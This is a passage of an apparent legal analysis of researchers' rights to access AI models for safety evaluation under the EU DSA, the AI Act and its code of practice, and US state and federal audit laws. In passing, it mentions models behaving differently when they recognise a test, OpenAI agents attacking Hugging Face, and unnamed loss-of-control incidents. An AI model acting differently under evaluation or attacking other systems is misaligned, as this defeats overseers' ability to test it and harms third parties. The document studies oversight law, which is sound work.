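The Lyon team asked for records, but an AI safety researcher might want ChatGPT's weights, its activations or a version of the model to test. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data" for this purpose, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether the term covers any of these.

The delegated regulation's preamble gives examples of data researchers can request, including data on what users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, tests of new features before release, and records of changes to content moderation systems. These examples suit social networks and online shops better than AI developers, and none resembles a model's weights. However, according to the preamble, the types of data available to researchers may change.

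The best argument for including weights comes from the DSA's preamble, which gives "training data and algorithms" as examples of the data regulators may demand under Article 40. The same article also uses the word "data" for what researchers may request. The delegated regulation also provides for secure environments where researchers analyse material they cannot take away, and requires the operator to give them enough computing power. Such an environment could give a researcher the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described.

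OpenAI could reply that Article 40 entitles regulators, but not researchers, to an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a company's algorithms. This suggests that legislators intended researchers to receive less. OpenAI would also have an obvious trade secrets objection. The researcher would then have to show why studying a risk to people in the EU required the weights when ChatGPT's answers were available. Apollo's evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test might help, but a regulator could easily conclude that logs of real conversations would solve the same problem at less risk.

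A testing interface is harder to bring within Article 40. The article mentions APIs as a way to deliver data, but a testing interface produces answers that did not exist when the researcher applied. Under the delegated regulation, a company that claims it cannot provide data may justify the claim on the ground that the data does not exist. A researcher would do better to request the results of tests that OpenAI has already run.

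Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA offers a chance to "look under the hood of ChatGPT more broadly", because everything from its training data to the ranking of its outputs affects the information people receive. They base this on OpenAI's duty to assess the risks of its service, and do not claim that researchers can obtain the model. Access to the model itself is more plausibly a matter for the AI Office, which has separate powers under the EU's AI Act. Researchers using Article 40 are more likely to get outside-the-box access, such as logs, test results and changelogs. The company must also supply any documentation they need to understand the data, which can include descriptions of a system's architecture.

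### Democracy Reporting International's lawsuits against X

Researchers have tested in court whether they can themselves enforce the right to access public data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, sued X twice under Article 40(12), which also applies to public data on ChatGPT.

DRI made its initial request in April 2024. X asked for more information twice, announced in July that it would review the application, and then sent nothing until November, when DRI asked about the outcome and learned that it had been rejected. On 22 January 2025, DRI applied again, this time only for data about the German federal election on 23 February. It went to court on 4 February without waiting for X to finish its review.

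The Berlin Regional Court ordered X on 6 February to provide all its publicly available data until 25 February. GFF, a civil rights group that supported the lawsuit, reports in *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* that it and DRI asked the court to impose a penalty payment. X objected to the order and asked for several judges to be removed from the case, and the court granted one of those requests. By the time the court heard the objection, the election was over and the order had expired.

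On 13 May the court revoked the order and made DRI and an individual researcher who had joined the claim pay the costs. The Berlin Regional Court's *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* explains that they had waited too long for an urgent procedure. More than two months had passed between X's rejection in November and the lawsuit, and the court treated the January application as a narrower version of the earlier one. The court did not decide whether DRI was entitled to the data, but it accepted that researchers in Berlin could sue X there, even though its European base is in Ireland. It also described Article 40(12) as giving researchers an individual right to access.

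DRI moved faster on its next project, which concerned the Hungarian election of April 2026. It applied on 5 November 2025, received a rejection on 12 December and sued five days later. A different judge at the Regional Court dismissed the claim on 23 December, holding that the German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed.

On 17 February 2026, almost two months before the Hungarian election, the Berlin Court of Appeal overturned that decision and ordered X to give DRI access to public data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reported that the order took effect immediately. German procedure did not allow the court to threaten X with a fine in advance for this kind of order, so DRI would have had to return to court if X had disobeyed.

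In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain that the court recognised a right that researchers can enforce directly, without waiting for the Commission to act. The court treated the denial of data as comparable to a civil wrong, which allowed DRI to sue where the research suffered. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI did not qualify because it was "an activist organization with political objectives". Alvarado Rincón and colleagues work for DRI and GFF, so they have an interest in presenting the victory as important, but the court's reasons support them on these points.

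The venue matters because, as they point out, litigation in Ireland is expensive and most large platforms have their European headquarters there. German courts and lawyers charge statutory fees based on the value of the dispute, which the Regional Court set at only €6,000 in DRI's earlier case. A small non-profit could plausibly afford to lose a case of that size.

The ruling does not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. The Berlin court considered the case too urgent to refer questions to the EU's top court, which could have settled them for every member state. In Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*, DRI's lawyers describe the judgment as final. That is accurate for the urgent procedure, but X could still contest the right in full proceedings.

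A Berlin non-profit could use the same reasoning to sue OpenAI over public data from ChatGPT. The harder question would be which data is public. In 2025 the Regional Court read Article 40(12) largely as a duty not to obstruct researchers. A researcher might therefore argue that OpenAI cannot close an account merely for sending automated questions about an election through an interface anyone can use. OpenAI could respond that an answer written for one user is private, or that it was not data until the researcher asked for it. Nobody appears to have tested either argument.

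### The Commission's decision against X

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed their applications badly, and limited how much data they could collect. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the Commission also found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and that X had 90 working days to remedy the infringement.

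The decision could help many researchers at once, but it did not itself grant access to anyone X had rejected, and the fine does not compensate them. The Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches in mid-July 2026, more than seven months after the decision. By then the Hungarian election that DRI wanted to study was over, so DRI's own lawsuit had been a much faster remedy.

X has challenged the fine before the EU's General Court. TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations* quotes the company as alleging "grave procedural errors" and "a tortured interpretation" of its duties. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). No judgment has been reported. A ruling on what Article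 40(12) requires would carry far more weight across the EU than the Berlin decisions, and would affect OpenAI as well as X. But the General Court could instead annul the fine on procedural grounds without deciding what Article 40(12) requires.

The dispute has exposed researchers to political pressure. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a US House of Representatives committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including some associated with DRI. The US has also sanctioned some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. A researcher who depends on American funding or travels to the US may reasonably hesitate to sue an American company.

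### Reasons and appeals after an account suspension

The DSA's rights for suspended users are separate from Article 40. They depend on what the service does with users' information, not on whether the user is a researcher or the service is very large.

| Right | Services bound | What the user gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store information for their users | The facts and rule behind the decision, any use of automation, and the ways to contest it | No later than the start of the restriction |
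| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms, which store users' information and also spread it to the public; most small companies are exempt | A reasoned decision by the company, which cannot rely on automation alone | The user has at least six months to complain; the company must answer without undue delay |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms, with the same exemption | A non-binding decision by an independent body that a regulator has certified | Normally 90 days, or up to 180 in a complex case |

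Suppose OpenAI closes the account of a researcher who was testing whether ChatGPT writes phishing emails. If Article 17 applied, OpenAI would have to identify the rule, explain why the researcher's prompts broke it and describe the facts it relied on.

Article 17 may not apply to ChatGPT, because its designation as a search engine does not make it a hosting service. A researcher could argue that OpenAI also hosts information, since it stores users' conversations and files at their request. Published accounts of ChatGPT's status differ. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT already had the general duties of online platforms and search engines before its designation, while Vermeulen and Lemoine mention only those of search engines.

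An ordinary ChatGPT account would be harder to bring within Articles 20 and 21, because a private conversation does not spread information to the public. A public gallery where users share their own chatbots would fit the definition better, as would a site such as Hugging Face, where researchers upload models for others to download. A researcher suspended from one of these could probably use all three rights, unless the company was small enough to be exempt.

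The three rights cover restrictions that a company imposes because a user's information is illegal or breaks its terms, so none of them helps when a developer rejects an application for access. Rejected applicants for API credits, for example, have not had anything restricted. The people who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's technical fault would also struggle to use these rights, because OpenAI did not accuse them of breaking a rule.

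Article 14 of the DSA applies more broadly, to every type of intermediary service, including search engines. It requires providers to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A researcher suspended from ChatGPT could argue that OpenAI had ignored the freedom of scientific research, which the EU's Charter protects. They could complain to the coordinator in their own country or sue. However, Article 14 does not entitle them to an individual statement of reasons, so they might have to guess at OpenAI's justification before challenging it.

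Courts have enforced the duty to give reasons for individual users. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher whose X account had become harder for others to find. It held that X had failed to explain the restriction properly. X is an online platform, so Mekić did not face the uncertainty that a ChatGPT user would about how the service is classified.

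The out-of-court bodies are the closest thing the DSA offers a suspended user to an independent appeal. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform must cover the body's fees if it loses. But a certified body's decision is not binding, so a platform can pay the fees and keep the account closed. The researcher can still go to court, where the body's reasoned decision would be useful evidence.

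## Evaluator access under the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, only the European Commission can force a developer to give access to its model. It does so through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. A researcher who has been refused access benefits only if the Commission appoints them to examine a model, or if the developer has promised access under a voluntary code of practice.

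### What the Commission can demand

The Commission usually starts with documents. *Article 91* lets it request the records that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it begins an evaluation.

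When the Commission demands access to a model, the Act requires it to tell the developer in writing why it wants access, on what legal basis and by when. The Act does not give researchers a right to written reasons when a developer refuses them access.

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,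 whichever is higher. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" was not backed by a comparable penalty.

But the Commission can demand access only for its own evaluations. It could not use Article 92 to order OpenAI to let a university team study ChatGPT's activations for a paper.

### How a researcher can take part

A researcher can apply to carry out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission normally selects independent experts through a public call, and may keep a list of qualified experts to appoint later without another call. It considers whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but METR and Apollo would have to explain their November 2026 agreements with OpenAI, while a researcher whom developers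 have always refused would have little to explain.

An appointed expert might see more of a model than any outsider has so far, but the Commission chooses the model and the question. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate information security, and the developer can object to their appointment. A rejection is a decision about the applicant, so the Commission must give reasons, and the applicant could probably challenge it before the EU's General Court. A successful challenge would only put the applicant back in contention for the appointment.

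The researcher could also take evidence to the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office. The European Commission lists 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. They include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and Miles Brundage of AVERI. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the members must agree, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Article 90* provides that the Commission "may" then use its powers, so an alert does not oblige it to act.

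The panel is more useful to a researcher who has found a danger than to one who has only been refused access. A researcher who showed through ordinary queries that a model could plan attacks on power stations might persuade the panel to issue an alert, and the AI Office could then obtain the deeper access that the developer had denied. A researcher who can report only a refusal has not identified a risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but only for the panel's own work.

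Article 89 of the Act gives the right to lodge a complaint to "downstream providers", who build AI systems on a model and put them on the market or into service. A researcher who has released a free fact-checking app based on the model might qualify, but one who has built a tool solely for scientific research probably would not, because the Act generally excludes such tools. The complaint must also allege that the developer broke the Act, which does not itself require developers to give researchers access.

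Other researchers can send information to the AI Office, but the Act has no procedure for handling it. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale. However, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority could do little about a refusal except pass the complaint on.

### What the code's signatories promised

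The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the commitments to outside evaluators, with separate ones for testing a model before release and for access afterwards. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission accepts it as one way for developers to show they comply with the Act.

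| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, alongside the developer's own staff | An "adequate number" of independent external evaluators get free access |
| Who qualifies | Evaluators with expertise in the risk and in testing models, who have secure systems and agree to protect any confidential information they need | Applicants who meet criteria that the developer must publish |
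| Access | "Adequate" access, which can include activations and a version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought where available |
| Time | Enough to do the work; at least 20 business days suits most evaluations | No set period |
| Exceptions | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the developer searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |

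The commitment on access after release is more useful to a researcher the developer does not already know. The code defines an independent external evaluator as any person or organisation that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. An unaffiliated individual can therefore qualify, although OpenAI's credit programme would exclude them. But the developer writes the selection criteria, which need only be "suitable", and could ask for security measures that an individual cannot afford. It also decides in the first instance how many evaluators are "adequate".

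The research must concern a systemic risk. The code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A study of whether a model helps criminals automate phishing on a large scale could qualify, but a comparison of how politely it answers in Kiswahili and English would not.

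The "similarly safe or safer" exception mainly covers models that add little risk beyond that of models already available. Suppose a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has been through the full risk assessment. If the new version scores no higher on the tests for a given risk and the developer foresees no new way for it to cause harm, the developer need not give outsiders access to study that risk. The developer makes this judgement itself and must justify it to the AI Office, but a refused researcher has no right to see the justification.

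The exception for failing to find evaluators could cause more disputes. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer could publish such a call, reject everyone who answered and release the model without outside testing. It would have to explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough. But it would not have to tell the rejected applicants why it considered them unqualified.

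Once evaluators have access to a released model, the code bars the developer from taking "legal or technical retaliation" against them for their testing or what they publish, and from training its models on their test material without permission. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

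Closing an evaluator's account over an unwelcome paper would clearly be technical retaliation. The protection probably does not cover a subscriber who tests the model without having been admitted as an evaluator. It also does not clearly stop the developer from rejecting an evaluator's next application, because a rejection is neither a lawsuit nor a technical measure. The 30-day limit is still much better for researchers than OpenAI's 2025 evaluator contract, which let the company withhold approval of a paper indefinitely.

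The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so a researcher it refuses access cannot rely on the code's commitments, although Meta must still comply with the Act by other means.

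It is unclear whether any signatory has published its criteria for evaluators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programmes do not fulfil the code's commitment, because they subsidise use of standard models, whereas signatories also promise free access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Until a developer publishes its criteria, rejected applicants can complain that the criteria are missing but cannot show that they met them.

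### How much access is adequate

Signatories to the code promise evaluators "adequate" access before release, including activations and other technical details "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues try to make this definition usable by matching each of the three standards to a level of access.

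| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, meaning limited access to internals, such as the probability of each word and some activations, plus fine-tuning | Substantial, such as figures on how well the safety filters work | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
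| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as the developer's full test reports | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | More innovative |

An evaluator could use these levels to make a vague complaint specific. Suppose a developer's new model is far better at hacking than its last one, and the developer gives outside evaluators a week of ordinary queries. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the evaluators received AL1 access when the release called for at least AL2. The code offers some support for this complaint. According to its preamble, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

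The developer could answer that the code does not tie a particular jump in capabilities to a particular level of access. Charnock and colleagues propose that link, but their proposal does not bind the AI Office. The code also defines best practice as what developers of these models generally accept as working best, so if they all limit outsiders to black-box access, they can argue that this is best practice. A refused evaluator would do better to argue from the state of the art, which the code defines by reference to the forefront of research and technology.

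The time allowed is easier for a reviewer to check, because the code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the code was published. Anthropic might have had a good reason for the shorter period.

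The code specifies which versions of the model evaluators receive after release. Charnock and colleagues count access to raw chains of thought and to versions without safety training as black-box access. A developer could therefore keep this promise without giving evaluators access to activations. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn that evaluators who work remotely could expose a model to theft, and they consider working on the developer's premises preferable but not yet feasible. A developer could cite that risk to withhold activations, but the risk would not justify withholding the black-box access the developer had promised.

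### A complaint about ignored criteria

Suppose a two-person laboratory in Vienna studies whether AI models can plan cyberattacks. A signatory's published criteria require encrypted storage and two years' experience in cyber evaluations. The laboratory meets both requirements and applies for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, but the signatory rejects the application in one sentence.

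The code contains no appeal for rejected applicants, so the laboratory sends the AI Office the criteria, its application and the rejection. The AI Office could raise the matter informally with the developer or request the developer's records under Article 91. Signatories promise to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give it to the AI Office on request. If the record showed that the developer had rejected every applicant who had criticised it, the AI Office would have good evidence that the developer's selection process was a sham.

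A single breach of the code is not automatically a breach of the Act. Under the code's own terms, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a developer may comply with the Act by other means. The AI Office would have to decide whether the developer's monitoring of systemic risk was still adequate without the laboratory. If it was not, the Commission could fine the developer or, if the developer offered to reform its process for selecting evaluators, make that offer binding. Neither outcome would guarantee the laboratory access, because the developer could satisfy the Commission by admitting other evaluators.

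The AI Office must answer the laboratory's letter but does not have to investigate. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to an EU institution in an official language must receive an answer in the same language. The AI Office may reply only that it has noted the information. The Charter's duty to give reasons applies to decisions, and the Commission could argue that an acknowledgement is not a decision and so requires no reasons.

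If the AI Office did nothing, the laboratory could consider suing the Commission for failure to act. It would first have to formally call on the Commission to take a specific action. If the Commission did not state its position within two months, the laboratory would have another two months to bring the case before the General Court. A letter saying that the Commission does not intend to investigate would count as stating its position, so it could defeat the claim.

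The laboratory would face a bigger problem with standing. An individual can normally sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them, or one that would have concerned them directly and individually, but the demand the laboratory wants from the Commission would be addressed to the developer. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its rules on banana imports. The EU's top court held that the Commission could choose whether to bring such a case and private parties could not force it to. The AI Act uses similarly discretionary language, under which the Commission "may" request documents and demand access.

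The laboratory could instead ask the Court to annul the letter refusing to investigate. The judges would ask whether the laboratory could have challenged the measure it had requested. The usual test comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which an importer of clementines contested a decision addressed to Germany. The Court held that the importer could challenge the decision only if it affected the importer because of characteristics or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. Importing clementines did not set it apart, because anyone could take up that trade at any time.

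The laboratory could argue that it differs from the importer because it had already applied, met the criteria and been rejected. The Commission would probably reply that any evaluator can apply, and that investigating the developer would not change the laboratory's legal position. The Commission's reply is more convincing, since the developer could lawfully choose another evaluator even after an investigation. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim under the AI Act.

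Competition law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. If the Commission rejects a formal competition complaint from someone with a legitimate interest, that person can obtain a reasoned decision and challenge it in court. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that the Commission need not investigate every complaint but must examine each one carefully and explain any rejection. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent rights. Even a downstream provider has a right to comment only if the Commission opens proceedings after its complaint and then plans to close them.

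The laboratory could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies and accepts complaints from anyone living or based in the EU. This is a realistic way to deal with an unanswered letter. The Ombudsman is independent of both the developer and the Commission, but can only make recommendations, not order the developer to grant access.

### Requests for the Commission's documents

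The laboratory has a stronger right to see documents. A 2001 EU regulation lets any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, request documents the Commission holds without giving a reason. The Commission must reply within 15 working days, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases, and must give reasons for any refusal. The laboratory can then ask it to reconsider, under the same time limits. If the Commission refuses again or does not reply, the laboratory can go to the General Court or the Ombudsman. It has standing before the court because the decision is about its own request.

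The most useful document would be the developer's Model Report, which signatories must send to the AI Office by the time they release a model. The public receives at most a summary, but the AI Office normally gets the report without redactions. The code of practice requires the report to describe the access given to external evaluators who tested the model before release and explain why the developer chose them. If no external evaluators tested the model, the developer must justify relying on an exception. A researcher who had answered the developer's public call could compare that explanation with what the developer had told them.

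The Vienna laboratory would probably learn less, because it applied for access after release, and the report does not have to mention applicants rejected at that stage. The developer's records might explain the decision, but the Commission can disclose only documents it holds. If the AI Office has never asked for those records, the laboratory cannot get them from the Commission.

The Commission can also refuse to disclose a document if disclosure would harm the developer's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a cartel investigation would cause this harm, without examining each one. The Commission might seek a similar presumption for AI Act files. The laboratory should therefore ask only for the few paragraphs on how the developer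 selected its evaluators, which are less likely than the whole report to contain trade secrets.

A successful lawsuit may not produce the documents quickly. In May 2022 a *New York Times* journalist asked the Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission said it did not hold them. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. The judgment required the Commission only to reconsider the request.

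### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission had said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. A developer that still has no criteria for evaluators can no longer count on that leniency.

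It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers to gain access to a model or fine a developer. On 9 October 2026 it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, and technical developments such as self-improving AI systems. The Commission has not named the incidents or said whether the panel issued an alert. If the panel voted to issue one, the AI Office could consider an evaluation, but the Office would still decide whether to bring in outside experts.

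The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and certain steps in an investigation restart that period. In urgent cases that threaten serious harm, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates, but it has no comparable emergency power to give a refused researcher temporary access while it considers their complaint.

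## Audit and researcher access laws in the United States and the United Kingdom

American lawmakers have done more to make developers hire auditors than to let researchers study models. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028, but this requirement will not give access to researchers whom those developers refuse. In the United Kingdom, ministers can make rules that would give researchers information from some online services, but have not yet done so.

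### A duty to be audited and a right of access

A developer can meet a duty to be audited by hiring an auditor of its choice, but a right of access belongs to the researcher, who can take a refusal to a regulator or court.

Suppose a university researcher asks a developer for a model's activations, and the developer refuses. The developer then hires an accounting firm for its annual audit. The firm reads internal records, interviews staff and reports that the developer followed its own safety policy. The developer has complied with the audit law without giving the researcher the activations or explaining its refusal.

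American audit laws and bills mostly require auditors to check whether a developer followed its frontier AI framework, a published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Auditors can often do this from paperwork, so an accounting firm that audits a developer may not have seen the model's activations. The table compares the main American laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Access the auditor gets | Must a developer explain a refusal to a researcher? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
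|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | No | No private lawsuits |
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit required | None | No | Only the state attorney general can seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Anyone who wants an audit | Whatever the contract allows | No | No audit duty to enforce |
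| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a register of auditors, not a duty to hire one | None from registration alone | No | No audit duty to enforce |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit required | None | No | No private lawsuits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In House committees | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | No, but a verifier must report limits on its own access | Only federal and participating state attorneys general |

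### State laws

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's results.

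According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. If the developer withheld something essential, the auditor could refuse to complete the audit, which would leave the developer in breach of the law. However, the developer could look for a less demanding auditor the next year.

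The two sides could easily disagree about what is reasonably necessary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* offers some evidence from simulated audits in which small neural networks acted as the auditor. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In tests on four open-weight language models, the first layer of activations made the crucial difference in detecting lies.

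An Illinois auditor could cite these results when asking for activations to check a claim about deception. The developer could reply that the largest model in the experiments had only 72 billion parameters, and that an auditor checking whether the company followed its own policy does not need to repeat the company's experiments. The second reply is stronger because it rests on the auditor's duties under the statute.

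California and New York require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that refused every evaluator could comply by reporting that none took part.

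If a developer promised in its framework to have every new model tested by outsiders and then released one without such testing, a refused researcher could send the evidence to California's attorney general, who can seek a civil penalty. However, the attorney general would not have to act, and the developer could keep its promise by inviting someone else to do the testing.

The researcher could not bring the case personally. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's RAISE Act expressly bars private lawsuits, as does the Illinois law, but California's SB 53 has no equivalent wording. That omission probably does not help the researcher, because California's Supreme Court held in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) that a statute lets private individuals sue only if the legislature clearly intended it to. SB 53 does let certain employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers,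 but that does not cover a researcher outside the company.

SB 53 also does little to help researchers learn about accidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* points out that developers must report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and that the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The outside inquiry into that attack therefore depended on OpenAI's consent.

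Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria.

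Under the text of *SB 813* published by GovBuddy (2026), a university or non-profit can be an auditor, so a research group could apply for designation. Designation would give the group a credential to show a developer who doubted its competence, but no right of access to the developer's models. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to commission audits. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system underwent an audit meeting the agency's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer worried about lawsuits might pay for such an audit, but would still choose the auditor and negotiate the scope.

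### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors who introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day and lists no further action as of September. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

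The bill would create two kinds of outside check, one of which is an annual audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its framework. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying.

A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, which is a more demanding question than whether it followed its own policy. The developer would choose from verifiers licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry.

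A licensed verifier would have much stronger rights than Apollo has under its agreement with OpenAI. Suppose a verifier asks for three months of monitoring logs and receives only one month's worth. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the verifier to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the missing logs were reasonably necessary, the developer would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

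The developer would not have to give the verifier written reasons, but its security and confidentiality rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A court could check a restriction against that standard, which would give the verifier nearly the same protection as written reasons that a court could review.

The researcher who wanted activations would have none of these rights. They could read a public version of the verifier's report, in which the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction. If a redaction looked too broad, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary would have 30 days and could read the unredacted report. A researcher could not start this independent review. The researcher also could not use the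 Freedom of Information Act to obtain verifiers' reports from the Commerce Department, because the bill exempts them. A European researcher can ask the Commission for the equivalent documents and contest a refusal.

The researcher might gain access as a subcontractor. The bill lets verifiers pass specialised work to other organisations, so a verifier with little experience of model internals could bring in the researcher's laboratory. The laboratory would have to meet the verifier's own rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and might be unable to publish its findings.

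Researchers who discovered a serious incident could report it confidentially to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review reports from the public. A convincing report might still lead to an extra assessment, because the Under Secretary could order one at any time if needed to monitor a significant change in risk.

American courts would be unlikely to infer a right for researchers to sue. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can enforce a federal statute only if Congress intended to give them both a right and a remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general enforce the audit and verification duties.

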